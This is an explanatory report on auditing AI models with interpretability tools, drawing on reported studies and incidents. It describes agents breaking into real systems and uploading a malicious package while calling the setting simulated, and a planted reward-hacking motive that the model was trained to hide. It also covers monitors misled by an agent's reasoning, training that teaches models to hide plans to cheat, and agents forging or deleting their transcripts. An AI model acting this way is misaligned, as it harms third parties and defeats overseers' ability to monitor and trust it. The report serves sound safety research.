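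Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that a model's beliefs about grading can drive its choices. In their experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a hidden instruction promised a reward for even ones. Without the hidden instruction, the model always gave an odd number. Raising the promised reward made even numbers more common, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the model's representation made odd numbers more common. This doesn't confirm the description of Mythos Preview, which is a different model doing a different task.

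### Searching for a hidden motive

Auditors of a real model rarely learn whether they found the true cause of its behavior, but researchers can measure an audit's success if they plant the cause themselves. For one such test, researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the system that rates answers during training. Its training texts described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

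Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate this model. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, so the test was largely about what the model believed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read autoencoder descriptions but had no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

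In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the activations behind the reply. Some of these descriptions referred to the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias.

A success rate of 12% is low for a single investigation, but investigations can be repeated. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

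1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72%

compared with 26% for agents that succeed 3% of the time. An auditor would still have to recognize the correct report among the ten.

Two design choices in the test may have helped the agents that used descriptions. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, because they thought the original rules undervalued it.

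The benefit of the descriptions depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the texts from the first stage of training, they usually found the invented study quickly, and the descriptions added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected to find the cause, and did worse. The descriptions helped in this case, mainly by linking a habit to its motive. They did not help the agents find significantly more odd habits in any condition.

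The Jacobian lens has also revealed signs of planted motives. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that the readout included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code. Such words would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but they don't show whether the model is planning a trick or has spotted one.

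### Did the models think they were in a simulation?

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organization's computers. The testers told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems.

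Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to a false belief, because the models had often described their targets as part of the exercise. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and the harmful pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic then published a longer assessment, in which it added a fourth incident and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

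In the assessment's most informative experiments, the investigators changed what a model had seen or written at some point in the record, reran the model from there and checked whether it still took the harmful action. These experiments didn't use activations.

| Model | What the investigators added or changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the target was an established business | accessed it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
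| Claude Opus 4.7 | a notice on the target's system that access was forbidden | accessed it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Internal research model | a statement in its reasoning that the target was real | stopped in 100%, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model | a fictitious name in place of the real company's | never stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | stronger signs that the internet was real | left its test environment about as often as before |
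| Claude Mythos 5 | an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet | never uploaded malicious code by its original route |

Opus 4.7 found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. The model recognized that this company was real, describing it that way 89% of the time when investigators asked, but it also claimed to have permission 75% of the time. The belief that mattered was therefore about permission, and the model had hardly examined it. When investigators asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had none. Clear limits on the task and training to check permission would address this fault.

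The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. The investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to a separate copy of the model, which classed 66% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had classed only 31% that way. It failed to update properly, and the resulting false belief affected what it did.

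The goal of finishing the task seems to have encouraged the mistake. When the investigators told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its original target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after making its own target unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended, while continuing to attack other systems. A working exit command might have prevented some of the harm, regardless of what these models believed.

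### When better evidence doesn't change the action

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

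The model updated even less than the internal research model did. Copies that saw each tool output separately classed 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system, but in the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output that way for only 1% of actions. This failure to update was only part of the problem. When the investigators added signs that PyPI was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

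One explanation is that the model will accept a considerable risk of real harm, but not near certainty. Such an agent would act the same way whether it assigned a 10% or a 60% probability to the target being real, and would stop at 99%. Better evidence would make its belief more accurate but wouldn't make it safe, because the fault is in how much risk it accepts. Anthropic calls this recklessness. The explicit statement stopped the original upload, but in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

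Another experiment suggests that the model also had trouble abandoning a plan. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The effect resembles Bratman's idea that intentions resist reconsideration, although the model may just give more weight to recent text.

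The model's statements about its situation also changed as the record grew. Investigators paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to upload the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to between 5% and 25%, and then almost to zero after a program summarized the context to save space. After a second summary, it rose to about 40%. An auditor who asked only once could have got either answer, with odds that depended on when they asked.

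The activations provided weaker evidence. Autoencoder descriptions indicated that something was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often such descriptions appear when a model really is in a simulation. Some of them may also describe only what was on the screen. For example, "a real Stripe Checkout page" might mean that the page looked like the payment company's usual one, not that the model doubted it was in a simulation.

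A second tool showed that when the model called its environment simulated, its activations resembled those that precede words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves, but they agree with its other evidence that the model's stated confidence was not entirely genuine.

### Good behaviour in a suspected test

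In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its test agents internet access. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

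XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the model using invented identities to press a real developer to approve malicious code. It also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training may have helped, or the models may have realized they were being evaluated.

More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in a test. If awareness is responsible, removing it should bring the bad behaviour back. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a Claude model whose readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it otherwise concealed.

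The belief that a situation is fake can therefore have opposite effects. It seems to restrain a model that expects someone to judge its conduct, but it gave Mythos 5 a reason to continue. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic can't tell from these runs how often they would do the same on the real internet.

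### Monitoring agents as they work

Auditors can spend weeks examining one action, but a monitor has to assess vast numbers of actions quickly. Most monitors read what an agent writes and does, so an agent's mistaken beliefs can mislead them too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

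Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the internal research model's case, the commands and results alone didn't trigger an alarm. The monitor raised one only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model does more of its reasoning in its activations, people can check less of that reasoning by reading its text.

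This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

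An autoencoder takes too much compute to run on every token that a busy agent reads and writes. A linear probe could scan all of them for known problems and select passages for the autoencoder to describe more fully.

### Training a model to look good

Once developers have a readout of a model's bad intentions, they may be tempted to train the model until the readout no longer shows them. This training could remove the intentions, or it could change how the model represents them so that the readout misses them. The readout would look the same in both cases, so it would no longer help an auditor.

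Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) observed this with written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a model during training when its reasoning revealed plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its plans. Activations might be harder to disguise, but training changes them too.

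A company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one whose readout shows the fewest problems is also selecting for models whose problems the readout misses, even if the readout was never part of the reward. The company can reduce this risk by keeping some tools out of training and selection and using them only for a final check.

Training can also change a readout because the model has really improved. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readout. To test whether the representations behind those words contributed to the better behavior, the researchers removed them, and most of the improvement disappeared. A test like this can distinguish a readout that reflects a real change from one that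 only looks better.

### What outside auditors can do

Most outside auditors can't see activations. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the limited evidence available to investigators after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Staff from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

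The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read the transcripts and had researched ways to forge or delete them. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. An agent's log is much better evidence if the company keeps it somewhere the agent can't write to.

Auditors who can run the model have far more options, even without access to its activations. They can show it the evidence piece by piece, ask the same question in several ways, and edit the record to see which beliefs affect its actions. These methods produced most of the stronger findings in Anthropic's assessment. To use them, auditors need the company to preserve the exact version of the model and let them edit its context. Some of the experiments also required writing part of the model's reasoning for it.

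This kind of access currently depends largely on what companies agree to. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week investigation of its four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a broader plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anyone with enough computing power can read the activations of open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and several trained autoencoders.

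The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Organizations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the United States, when a lender refuses someone credit, that person has a right to the specific main reasons. None of these rules requires anyone to record activations, so a company could comply with them and still be unable to tell whether a bad decision came from a false belief or a bad aim.

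The AI Act also allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. This access might extend to experiments on activations. The Act gives private auditors no equivalent right, so they have to negotiate access with each company.
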